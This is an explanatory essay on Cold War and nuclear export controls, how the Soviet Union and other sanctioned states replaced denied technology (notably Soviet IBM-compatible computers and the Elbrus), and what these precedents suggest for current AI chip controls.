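# How sanctioned states replaced denied technology: Soviet computers, nuclear embargoes and the lessons for AI

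## The embargoes, the ways round them and how a lag is measured

An export control is a legal limit on selling a listed product, or the knowledge needed to make it, to a listed country or buyer. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used export controls to keep computers, machine tools and other strategic goods out of the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and communist China. From the 1970s governments also restricted sales to countries they suspected of building nuclear weapons or missiles, including India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq and Iran. Since 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China.

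Sanctioned states looked for substitutes, meaning whatever they could use in place of products they could not buy. Soviet-bloc factories built machines that ran IBM's programs. Other countries bought through middlemen, designed their own equipment or made do with older methods. Some substitutes worked adequately within a few years, while others came late and in small numbers, and worked badly.

Most of the disputes concerned dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Nobody in the Western alliance argued for selling missiles to the Soviet Union, but computers were harder to decide on because a machine that processes oil-survey data can also help to design a nuclear warhead.

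### CoCom

The United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the system in detail. The founders agreed on the framework in November 1949 and began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* lists the final 17 members, which also included Spain and Australia. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside as neutrals. They could supply some of the controlled goods, and they cooperated with CoCom informally and a little unpredictably. CoCom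 closed on 31 March 1994, after its members had concluded that an East–West embargo was no longer appropriate, and was succeeded by the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

CoCom was never based on a treaty, and OTA doubted that its members had even a written understanding. Several European governments had questioned whether the embargo was legal, and some feared for their neutrality. Members then had to be discreet to keep the group together. West German officials told OTA that ratifying a treaty would force governments to defend the embargo in their parliaments, and that France would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

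In the early years, US aid gave Western Europe much of its reason to comply with the embargo. In 1949 the aid came to nearly $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the US threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. It never carried out the threat, and by 1955 trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

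CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Nearly all the arguments were about the industrial list, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without special permission. They could sell List II goods up to a set quantity, and List III goods freely as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. By one estimate that OTA reproduced, the embargo list had 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War, and 149 in 1976. CoCom began controlling computers in 1958.

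A firm that wanted to sell a List I product could ask its government to seek an exception, a one-time permission that every member had to approve. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* says this rule gave each member a veto, which the United States used most often. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and refused 31. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31. It also made the most requests, roughly half of the total in the 1970s, because American firms led the world in computers and computers dominated the exceptions.

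The refusal rate of 3 per cent understates how much trade the embargo prevented. In 1976 CoCom approved 884 requests worth $162 million and refused 36 worth $24 million. Applicants withdrew another 36 worth $187 million, more than all the approved sales together. Some of those deals may have collapsed for commercial reasons, but the count of refusals still leaves out the large sales that exporters gave up on and those that nobody proposed because they would obviously have been refused.

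CoCom had no power to punish anyone. Each government enforced the rules against its own firms under its own law. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States controlled re-exports. A French company that had bought a controlled American product under licence needed a new American licence to sell it on. European officials resented this, and some suspected Washington of using licensing delays to help American competitors.

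### ChinCom and the China differentials

During the Korean War the allies set up a China Committee, ChinCom, to run a harsher embargo against China and North Korea. Galeev and Sastry describe CoCom as a tool for long-term competition with another superpower, and ChinCom as a punishment for China's part in the war. The extra restrictions on China, known as the "China differential", lasted until 1957.

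*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses Japanese, American, Chinese, British and French archives to reconstruct a second differential, under which CoCom controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union. In October 1968 the American delegation argued that no computer on the CoCom list should go to China, because computers could improve the yield of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. In 1969 the members simplified licensing for the Soviet Union but withheld the easier procedure from China for 42 items, to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. ChinCom, long dormant, formally ended in January 1972. Japan's prime minister hoped to take computers to Beijing as gifts that year but could not get CoCom's approval. By March 1975 the members had dropped every item except computers from the differential.

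### The Bucy Report: products and know-how

By the mid-1970s communist governments wanted factories and training more than finished machines. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, studied what the West should guard most closely. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy Report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force looked at airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as transistors and chips.

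The group separated products from the know-how to design and manufacture them. Buying a computer gives a country one machine, while learning to make computers lets it keep producing them and build later advances on that knowledge, which the seller cannot take back.

Bucy's group ranked 17 channels by how much know-how each carries. Turnkey factories (plants that a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run), licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked highest. Sales of products without operating and maintenance data ranked near the bottom, along with brochures and trade exhibits. The more actively the seller teaches, the higher the channel ranks. The group considered reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) a poor way to discover current manufacturing methods, although a foreign product does show a lagging country which approaches are worth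 pursuing.

That judgement is compatible with the Soviet bloc's long record of copying. Most of the bloc's important copies were functional copies, which run the original's programs or do its job without reproducing it part for part. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, defines technology as the know-how required to define, design, build, maintain and use a product. A sample machine and manuals help a great deal with defining a product, but much less with building it reliably and in quantity.

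The task force wanted governments to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed design and manufacturing instruction;
- "keystone" equipment, such as the one specialised machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary tools;
- products that come with sophisticated operating or maintenance knowledge.

The Board advised that most other product sales could go through quickly. Company executives and engineers filled most seats on the four subcommittees behind this advice, and their firms stood to gain from easier sales. That does not make the argument wrong, but the plated-wire factory described below suggests that even the most active channel can transfer less than the Board feared.

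In practice the advice widened the controls. The Defense Department began a list of militarily critical technologies that covered 15 broad fields, from computer networks to directed-energy weapons. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for present controls on China, attributes the expansion to know-how having both civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to separate permitted buyers from forbidden ones. Bucy's own group had added to this difficulty by warning that even commercial computers gave Soviet staff experience they could later use for military work. Several allies objected that their laws let them control equipment but not knowledge.

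### Nuclear-related controls

CoCom's atomic energy list applied only to communist buyers. India's nuclear test of 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful research, showed that other buyers also posed a risk. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It published common guidelines in 1978 and added a list of dual-use goods in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Like CoCom, the group has no treaty, and each member makes its own decisions on export licences.

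Mandatory UN Security Council sanctions bind every member state. In 1977 the Council banned arms sales to South Africa and help with its nuclear weapons. It cut off nearly all trade with Iraq in 1990, and from 2006 it banned supplying Iran with listed goods for uranium enrichment and related work. Governments also keep their own export-control lists. The US Entity List, which dates from 1997, names foreign companies and institutes that need a licence to receive American goods. Washington added many Indian and Pakistani organisations to it after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

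### Six ways to replace a denied product

A state that cannot buy what it wants in the ordinary way has six broad options.

| Route | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Legal purchase, through an exception or from a seller outside the embargo | Foreign currency and a willing supplier |
| Diversion: moving a controlled product to a forbidden user through false papers, front companies or third countries | Weak enforcement, and some way to get spare parts afterwards |
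| Copying | Samples or documents, and factories able to make the parts |
| Own design | Experienced designers, local components and people to write the software |
| An older or different method | A task that tolerates more cost, bulk or time |
| Doing without | A task that can wait or shrink |

States usually combine several ways round an embargo. In November 1962 the United States tried to delay an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe by stopping sales of large steel pipe. It acted through NATO because it knew that Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Washington could not stop sales from Britain, Italy and Japan. The Soviet Union found other suppliers and expanded its own pipe-making at the same time. OTA estimated that the pipeline was delayed by one year.

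Even a complete imported factory could produce far less than it was designed to. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes a Japanese turnkey plant at Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, an expensive, radiation-resistant type of computer memory. The Japanese firm handed over the plant in December 1976, the same year it gave up the product itself. The plant had a rated capacity of 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5 per cent of capacity. According to the analysts' information, the cause was poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

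Yerevan lacked absorption, the ability to put acquired technology into production, spread it and improve on it. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology policy, treats a country's absorption as the most important long-run question about any transfer. Absorption matters for every route in the table except the last, though a smuggled machine that does one job in one laboratory requires far less of it than a copied product line.

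When Soviet factories struggled to put a whole processor on one chip, designers often spread it over several simpler "bit-slice" chips, each handling a few bits of every number. Western firms avoided this approach with the same family of chip technologies because it was inefficient. Doing without was common in weapons design, where CIA analysts noted a Soviet tendency to avoid complex multi-purpose systems that depended on computers. Avoiding a technology can be sensible, but it can also hide a shortage, because there is no failed copy to count if nobody designed a system that needed the technology.

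### Lag and adjusted lag

Lag is the usual measure of how late a substitute arrives. It is the number of years between the first delivery of a product in the leading country and the first delivery of its equivalent in the sanctioned one. By Goodman's dates, the first large commercial transistor computer, the American Philco S-2000, appeared in 1958, and the M-220, a transistor version of an important Soviet machine, the M-20, appeared in late 1964. That gives a lag of about six years, although choosing different machines as equivalents would give a different answer.

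Comparing dates of first delivery also understates the follower's lag, because it ignores how many machines were built. Goodman estimated that Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and M-220 combined over about 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorized 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

The adjusted lag accounts for how many units a country made and how well they worked. For mainframes, the large central computers of the period, CIA analysts put the lag at seven to eight years, measured by first delivery. They judged that typical Soviet-bloc users were about four years further behind, or 11 to 12 years in all, after taking into account quantity, quality and performance for the money. The extra four years are a judgement, because there is no agreed way to convert scarcity or breakdowns into years.

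Neither figure means much until one knows how fast the leader is moving. Suppose that performance for the money doubles every D years in the leading country, and that the follower offers today what the leader offered L years ago. The leader has had time for L/D doublings since then, so the gap between them is

gap = 2^(L/D).

With a lag of seven years and a doubling time of two, the gap is 2^3.5, or about 11 times. The two years are an assumption for illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it:

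| Doubling time (D) | Gap at a lag of 7 years | Gap at a lag of 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 128 times | 2,048 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 45 times |
| 4 years | 3.4 times | 6.7 times |
| 8 years | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |

The adjusted lags in the right-hand column need to be read with caution. They partly reflect small production runs, which do not affect how fast a machine computes. The formula also assumes that progress is steady and that the follower matches the leader's old price as well as its old performance.

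The same delay matters more when a technology improves faster, which helps to explain why Bucy's group thought export controls were most effective on fast-changing technologies. A follower seven years behind gets more than half the leader's performance for the same money if performance at a given price doubles every eight years, but less than 1 per cent if it doubles every year.

An 11-fold gap can still be tolerable. A government may pay 11 times as much for the same computing, provided the work can be divided among many machines and the factories can supply them. A weapons designer who needs a fixed amount of calculation can also wait seven years for a machine that does it, and later advances at the frontier do not affect that job. But a firm that competes with the leader to sell computing has no fixed target, so at a constant lag it stays 11 times behind.

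## Three views of what the precedents show

People who have studied the embargoes explain lags of seven or eleven years in three ways. Some think denial gave the West time even though some technology got through. Others blame the sanctioned state's own institutions for making poor use of what they obtained. A third group expects any control to weaken as the technology ages and the target learns to manage without the supplier. Most of the writers below hold more than one of these views.

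### Denial buys time

Defenders of export controls want lead time, meaning the years in which one side has a capability that the other still lacks. They seldom claim that an embargo can stop a determined state, so a smuggled computer does not refute them. The buyer probably paid more for it and waited longer, and may struggle to get spare parts. Defenders care about how much sooner the rival would have had such machines if Western firms had been free to sell them.

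American defence officials made this case in the 1980s, partly from Soviet figures. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes. In one, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK) gathered weapons designers' requests for documents and single samples of Western equipment, and assigned most of the collection to the intelligence services. The other, a trade programme, bought manufacturing equipment in bulk. By the Soviets' own count, collectors fully or partly met about a third of the VPK's requests each year. The American officials took this as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security "do have an effect". They also held the bulk purchases largely responsible for roughly halving the West's lead in microelectronics within a decade, which implies that stopping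 such leaks should preserve some of the lead.

The unmet requests are weak evidence that the embargo worked. Designers may have asked for far more than they expected to get, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of export controls from that of catching spies. The officials' argument about complexity was better. To copy an advanced chip, an engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together and then master the manufacturing steps. The Pentagon therefore expected copying to slow and the gap in microelectronics to widen.

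Another argument for controls is that they save money. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that lost technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The United States paid once to develop a technology and again to counter the Soviet weapons that used it. On this argument, an embargo could be worth having even if nobody knew how long it had delayed its target.

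Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Yet the three lessons they draw are mostly about its limits:

- Denial needs several supplier countries to enforce it together. They cite a former head of the US export-control bureau who compared acting alone to "damming half the river".
- Governments have to know where controlled goods go after they leave the factory. CoCom often did not, and the two authors favour a registry of AI chips.
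- CoCom had nearly ideal political conditions and still could not enforce its rules perfectly, so hopes for present controls should be modest.

By the end of the essay they allow that CoCom's results may have been "mixed". They do not estimate how the Soviet Union would have done without the embargo, so the safest reading of their verdict is that the West kept its lead while the controls were in force.

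Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, goes further and suggests that export controls, along with NATO, may have been the key to the West's victory. He writes that a visitor to Russia after 1989 found a country closer to the America of the early 1950s than to the modern West. This describes a lag but does not show what caused it, and Marks offers a competing explanation. Moscow and Beijing chose to trade little with the West, and he thinks their isolation acted as an export barrier of its own. He wants a new CoCom aimed at China, but concedes that China's place in world trade would make this much harder.

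Supporters of today's chip controls have made both bold and modest claims for them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the controls "a new strategic asset" that could in time degrade an adversary's battlefield capabilities. The political scientist Jennifer Lind, in the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, says Biden's officials had a more modest aim, to slow China down and keep the American lead for as long as possible. She adds that the extra time is worth little unless the leading country uses it for research, skilled workers and better regulation.

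### The target's own institutions decide

Goodman gives the fullest version of this view for computers. A Soviet computer plant's most important target might be the number of processors it built, with printers and disk drives a lower priority. Because planners assigned customers to the plant, its manager gained little by installing machines properly or repairing them. Beating the target also invited a higher one the next year. American manufacturers, by contrast, won customers largely through service and software.

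This mattered more for computers than for most products. Goodman remarks that bringing computing into a national economy "is not like building army tanks". A computer is of little use until programmers, repair engineers and ordinary staff learn to work with it, often across several organisations. By 1979 Goodman thought the remaining problem was "more broadly and deeply systemic", and that hardware and the leadership's interest were no longer the critical limits. The obvious cure was to let independent service firms work across every ministry's territory, but this was politically dangerous for the Communist Party because people in other industries might demand the same freedom.

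Soviet buyers also hindered one another. Galeev and Sastry, who think CoCom worked, report from Soviet archives that a truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, argue from the Soviet experience that a country's rate of innovation generally depends more on its domestic organisation than on trade restrictions. In their view, if an economy is not organised to build on imported technology, cutting off the imports will not change how fast it innovates. They point out that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and that the technology gap did not close. This is suggestive, but a gap can shrink a good deal without closing,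 and the Pentagon believed that the microelectronics gap had shrunk in this way. Levin, Hsu and Cho accept that a short, precise list can delay access to particular technologies, but they object to broad controls. They quote *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, which advised in 1981 that the claimed benefits of wider controls "should be examined carefully" while Soviet innovation policy remained so ineffective.

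In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Michael Mastanduno similarly conclude that the Soviet Union was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". They take one example from the economist Philip Hanson's work on the Soviet chemical industry, where plant managers made British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise. Hanson found that the first wave of imported equipment left the industry dependent on foreign suppliers.

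It is still unclear whether controls on China will work. Levin and her colleagues thought in 2023 that China had organisational problems similar to the Soviet Union's, but Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025 that Chinese firms were far better than Soviet ones at absorbing and improving foreign technology.

### Denial breeds substitutes

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, came to this view by studying gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that concentrate the form of uranium used in weapons. After a study of 21 centrifuge programmes, he told MIT News' *3 Questions* in 2014 that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier "slowly disappeared" in the 1970s and 1980s. When the United States designed its policy in the 1950s, building a centrifuge took the best engineering tools of the day, but ordinary manufacturing later moved well past that level. Kemp concludes that governments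 can no longer rely on withholding the technology and should work on the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as security threats and prestige.

Kemp argues that a control can fail even if its target does nothing brilliant, because the tools available worldwide improve while the task stays the same. Lind and Mastanduno describe a different process, in which the target and the supplier both change their behaviour.

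Their argument begins with the supplier, whose officials promise a short list of controlled goods. The list grows because civilian and military technology overlap, presidents use export controls to punish unrelated conduct, and politicians do not want to look soft on a rival. A longer list is harder to enforce and costs allied firms more business, so allies ask for waivers or break the rules. The United States then applies its own law to foreign companies. When it did this over a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told their firms to ignore the American embargo.

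Meanwhile, the target learns to work around the controls. Chinese firms can set up a new front company within days of losing an old one, rent computing power abroad and redesign products around parts they can still get. Suppliers in third countries adapt too. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 as foreign makers designed satellites without American components. They conclude that controls work best at the start, before anyone has had time to adjust.

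Lind and Mastanduno also think CoCom had the easier task. The Soviet army threatened most members directly, and the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. They therefore oppose the new CoCom that Marks wants. A formal body would force allies to choose sides in public, and some might refuse to join.

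Their boldest claim is that export controls may speed up China's progress, because scarcity rewards firms that find ways to do more with less. Chinese successes under the controls don't prove this, because the same firms might have advanced faster with all the chips they wanted. Their narrower point, that a rival can be dangerous without the best technology, is easier to defend, since the Soviet Union trailed the United States for decades and remained dangerous throughout.

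### How one author can hold two views

Much of the disagreement over CoCom is between claims that can both be true. In an invented example, a country is ten years behind under an embargo and would be seven years behind with free trade. The embargo added three years to the lag, and the country's own failings account for the other seven. A defence official who said the controls worked would be right, and so would a historian who said they were not the main cause of the lag.

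The Pentagon's 1985 paper contains both opinions. It defends export controls but also attributes the Soviet Union's continuing need for Western technology to causes "endemic" to its system: poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation. The two opinions are compatible because a country that innovates badly needs foreign inventions more, and so loses more when it cannot get them. Levin and her colleagues draw the opposite inference, that a country unable to use foreign technology loses little by being denied it. Either can be right, depending on how much a country must learn before it can use the goods.

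Kemp also thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at centrifuges because of their own politics and bureaucracy, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. In his view, controls still hinder a few badly run programmes but no longer stop competent ones.

Lind and Mastanduno combine all three views. They blame Soviet institutions for the Soviet lag and expect China to find substitutes. But Mastanduno told the Texas National Security Review that controls are worth the effort if governments keep the list of controlled items short, though at best the controls contribute modestly to staying ahead. Lind said in the same interview that the current controls have probably bought some time.

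### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Lind and Mastanduno observe that CoCom plainly failed if its purpose was to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but they find the answer less clear if its purpose was to preserve a Western lead. Even among people who measure success by lead time, five factual questions remain unsettled.

The most useful evidence of how much of the lag the embargo caused would come from cases in which the controls changed and the Soviet economy did not. One could compare years of strict and loose licensing, or controlled goods with similar uncontrolled ones. It would also help to know whether the Soviets already lagged before the West refused any sales. Comparing goods could mislead, because CoCom tended to control the products in which the West was furthest ahead. A larger lag in those products might be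 the reason for the controls rather than their result.

The historian Chris Miller, as Lind and Mastanduno report, argues that copying itself kept the Soviet Union behind, because by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production plant, the technology had advanced. One way to test this is to compare the copies with original designs from the same country and period. Another is to look at copiers who faced no embargo. Goodman notes that Japanese companies also adopted IBM's computer architecture, and did so more successfully than anyone else, which suggests that copying does not always keep a country behind. If the embargo pushed Soviet planners into copying, then the embargo caused some of the resulting delay.

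How long a barrier lasts may depend on whether the denied technology keeps advancing. Kemp saw a barrier disappear, while the Pentagon expected one to grow. Both may have been right about their own subject, since the requirements for a basic centrifuge stayed the same while the leading chips kept changing. Judging another case requires knowing what performance the task needs, whether that requirement is rising, and when ordinary commercial equipment can meet it.

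It matters how many units the user needs. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Equipment for one shipyard was enough to do serious harm. Supplying a whole industry is different, and Lind compares the gap to that between building a concept car and running an assembly line. Judging whether a country can supply an industry requires production totals and yields, the share of a factory's chips that work. She warns that firms guard their yield figures closely.

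The last question is whether the target can absorb what it gets. This can only be judged after delivery, by how many hours a day the machine runs, how long repairs take, whether a second factory opens without foreign engineers and whether the next model improves on the first. Levin and colleagues doubted China's capacity partly because of how it organises research, noting for example that universities carried out only about 7 per cent of it in 2018. Lind and Mastanduno point instead to results, such as China's 80 per cent share of the world's solar-cell exports. Results are the better guide, although mastering solar cells does not show that an industry can make the most advanced chips.

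## Why the Soviet Union copied IBM, and how its own designs fared

Soviet engineers had been designing their own computers for about 20 years when, in January 1967, a government commission recommended building machines that could run IBM's programs. Critics say the decision killed an industry that might have competed with the West. But several Soviet teams kept producing original designs, and they relied on the same chip suppliers as the teams that copied IBM. Their record is the best available evidence of what the country gave up by copying IBM.

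### Soviet computers before 1967

Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev put the MESM, a small experimental computer, into use in 1951. Britain's EDSAC, the first computer of the same general type, had begun running in 1949, so the Soviet Union was then about two years behind. Goodman counts the MESM as the first computer of this type in continental Europe.

Lebedev moved to Moscow and from 1953 ran the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology (ITMVT), which designed most of the fastest Soviet computers. Wolcott's *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), the main study of these machines, draws on roughly a hundred interviews and on visits to nearly all the institutes concerned. Wolcott reports that Lebedev wanted the highest possible speed, even if a new computer could not run the programs written for the last one, and assumed that users would always be ready to rewrite them. That was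 reasonable for scientists with a few short programs, but not for a railway or a ministry that kept its records on a computer.

ITMVT's M-20 of 1958 had a nominal speed of 20,000 operations a second. The BESM-6, which passed its state tests in 1967, performed a million. Wolcott ranks it second in the world to the CDC 6600, which the American firm Control Data had introduced in 1964 and which performed three million. Goodman rates the BESM-6 lower, comparing its processor with that of the slower CDC 3600 and adding that poor memory, storage and printers kept the machine from using its full speed.

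Soviet factories were much further behind than Soviet designers. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimates that the factories made 5,200 computers of about 40 models between 1955 and 1969, against 90,000 computers made in the United States. Soviet workers assembled them in batches of about 20 and did much of the work by hand. No two Ural-2 computers were exactly alike, so a standard program would not run on all of them. The factories provided few programs and little repair service. Customers who repaired their own machines often changed the circuits, which made programs even harder to share. About half of the 1,220 installations that the CIA's analysts could identify were in research institutes.

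Estimates of how many machines of a given model were built differ widely. The CIA counted 80 M-20s and 120 M-220s, the transistor version, up to 1970, while Goodman later estimated perhaps 3,000 for the two combined. The CIA counted 32 BESM-6s by the same date, and Wolcott gives more than 350 by about 1980. The CIA worked from fragmentary reports and known installations, so it probably missed many machines, especially military ones. Even with all the missing M-20s and M-220s added, Soviet output would still be below a tenth of the American total.

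The Soviet Union tried to build its own family of compatible general-purpose computers. Bashir Rameev's design centre in Penza produced three related models, the Ural-11, Ural-14 and Ural-16, from about 1965. Customers were supposed to be able to move to a larger model without rewriting all their programs, but the models were only partly compatible. Goodman found the family hard to program and badly suited to business records, and doubted that the factory ever made more than 1,000 of them. IBM had built over 35,000 computers in its own compatible family, the System/360, by 1970.

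### The decision, 1966 to 1969

IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of large and small computers that shared one architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. Because the architecture did not depend on particular circuits, a Soviet factory could build a computer with different circuits that still ran IBM's software.

The most detailed account of how the Soviet government chose this architecture is computer-museum.ru's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Its author, V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, argued for IBM's design at the time and later became chief designer of the whole programme, so he is well informed but partisan.

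In 1966 Mikhail Sulim, who ran the computer directorate of the Ministry of the Radio Industry, ordered a study for a family of compatible computers named Ryad, the Russian for "row". ITMVT got the study first, but the ministry disliked its report and concluded that the institute was not interested. Both ITMVT and Rameev's centre in Penza were busy with their own machines.

On 27 January 1967, a joint commission of the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee on Science and Technology, led by the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, chose IBM's architecture. The stated purpose was to use software that IBM and its customers had already written. The main argument before the decision was about the embargo. Some questioned whether it made sense to copy a design without reliable access to its documents, or whether Soviet engineers should try to improve on it. According to Przhijalkovskiy, nearly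 every organisation involved then backed the commission, and nobody proposed an alternative. The two groups most likely to have proposed one had shown little interest in the project.

The Academy's Institute of Applied Mathematics argued for the IBM design on technical grounds, finding that programs for the IBM machines took up 1.5 to 3 times less memory than similar programs for the BESM-6 or another Soviet computer, the Vesna. Part of the saving may have come from IBM's data formats, which could hold a value in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, while the BESM-6 worked with 48-bit words. The institute was not a neutral judge, because it was the project's leading mathematical centre, but the saving mattered because Soviet computers had so little memory. Goodman explains that the software needed to translate a program from a convenient language into machine code could fill most of that memory. Programmers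 therefore kept writing in machine code into the early 1970s, and few people without technical training could use a computer.

On 30 December 1967 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers assigned the first four models to design teams in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow. During 1968 the Soviet Union brought in its East European allies. East Germany was already working on IBM-compatible machines and pressed for IBM's architecture, while others preferred a design from within the bloc, partly out of national pride. Czechoslovakia wanted features from computers made by Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens. The allies' chief designers adopted IBM's architecture in January 1969.

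Rameev, who had become deputy chief designer responsible for software, reopened the question that summer. He proposed switching to the ICL System 4 and the Siemens 4004, both built under licence from the American company RCA. RCA's design shared most of the System/360's ordinary instructions but needed a different operating system. Rameev pointed out that the Soviet Union already had some of the machines, that their technology was easier to get, and that the Europeans were willing to help. Sulim, by then a deputy minister, supported him.

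The Institute of Applied Mathematics, the chief designer and Przhijalkovskiy's own branch in Minsk objected to the change because they did not want to throw away the documents and international agreements they had prepared. They also argued that IBM's software was better and more popular, and that the Soviet Union could realistically obtain it despite the embargo. The Yerevan team did not oppose the change but warned of long delays. Dorodnitsyn told the State Committee in September that Soviet software was roughly where American software had been in 1960. In December the radio industry minister and a group of senior scientists, including Lebedev, decided to stay with IBM's architecture. Rameev and Sulim left the project.

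By 1969 Rameev, who had designed the country's own compatible family, was arguing for a foreign design. The choice was between copying IBM without its help and adapting a related machine with help from its maker, ICL. ICL's engineers could have taught Soviet factories how to build the machine, a kind of transfer that Bucy's task force later ranked among the most effective. The allies might well have blocked it for that reason. The CIA noted in 1971 that CoCom and American rules had so far kept the Soviet Union from obtaining modern production technology for chips, and the RCA licence might have given Washington a further say. Rameev's plan was attractive if the export licences were granted, but nobody in Moscow could promise that they would be.

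### Elbrus: the design that needed new parts

Copying did take resources away from original designs. Around 1970 ITMVT had two main candidates to succeed the BESM-6, the BESM-10 and the Elbrus. The radio ministry was re-equipping its factories for the IBM-compatible ES computers and could not support both. According to Wolcott, the Elbrus was chosen more for political than for engineering reasons, because its leader, Vsevolod Burtsev, had better connections in the Military Industrial Commission.

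The Elbrus programme was still well funded, and its engineers could draw on American work. They admired the Burroughs 700 series, whose hardware ran programs in high-level languages efficiently, and adopted many of its ideas. At first they worked from descriptions of its instructions and overall structure. They were first able to examine one closely in 1977, after the oil industry had bought a Burroughs B 6700. By then they had designed most of the Elbrus hardware themselves.

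The Elbrus-1 passed its state tests in 1979. Its makers advertised 12 million operations a second for a version with ten processors, but a source told the CIA that every Elbrus-1 he knew of had one processor, except for one machine with two. The one-processor version was officially rated at 1.5 million operations a second, only 50% faster than the BESM-6 it was meant to replace. The CIA thought even these figures were optimistic.

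ITMVT also built a special processor that let BESM-6 users run their old programs on an Elbrus. It ran 2.5 to 3.5 million operations a second, faster than the Elbrus-1's own processor. In *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*, Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott (1989) suspected that the special processor was the most heavily used one at many sites, or the only one used. More than 20 years after the BESM-6 first appeared, they still described it as the backbone of Soviet scientific computing.

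CIA analysts estimated that Soviet factories made five to ten Elbrus computers a year from 1979. The American firm Cray delivered a similar number, an average of seven supercomputers a year from 1976 to 1984, but its machines were far more powerful. The analysts, using information available in November 1984, did not expect the Soviet Union to have a supercomputer until 1985 at the earliest, nine years after the Cray-1 came out.

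The Elbrus-2 was supposed to close the gap, with an official speed of 125 million operations a second. A ten-processor version began work in February 1986. Its theoretical peak in floating-point arithmetic, the kind that scientific programs use most, was 94 million operations a second. The Cray-1 had a peak of 160 million ten years earlier. Peak figures overstate the advantage of Cray's designs, which worked best on long, regular lists of numbers. One processor of the later Cray X-MP had a peak more than 20 times that of one Elbrus-2 processor, but was only 5.7 times as fast on a standard set of 24 scientific routines. Even so, a lag of at least ten years is longer than the seven to eight years that the CIA estimated for the copied mainframes.

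Most of the delay came from parts and factories. ITMVT's task was to build the fastest machine possible and thereby force the rest of the industry to improve. Each new computer therefore needed new chips, circuit boards, power supplies and cables at once, from hundreds of enterprises that had little reason to disrupt their existing production. Often only one factory made a given part. The fast chips planned for the Elbrus-1, copies of a Motorola series, were not ready, so the designers had to use slower ones.

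When the fast chips arrived, many of them broke. At first, technicians replaced about five multi-chip modules a day. One estimate is that 12 to 18 months were lost because chips failed when engineers switched a processor on or off. According to an official 1985 analysis, an Elbrus-2 processor averaged 92 hours between failures. If ten processors fail independently at that rate, one of them fails about every nine hours. The others could keep running, and a skilled crew usually repaired the broken one in under an hour, but most institutes, unlike a nuclear weapons laboratory, could not afford such a crew.

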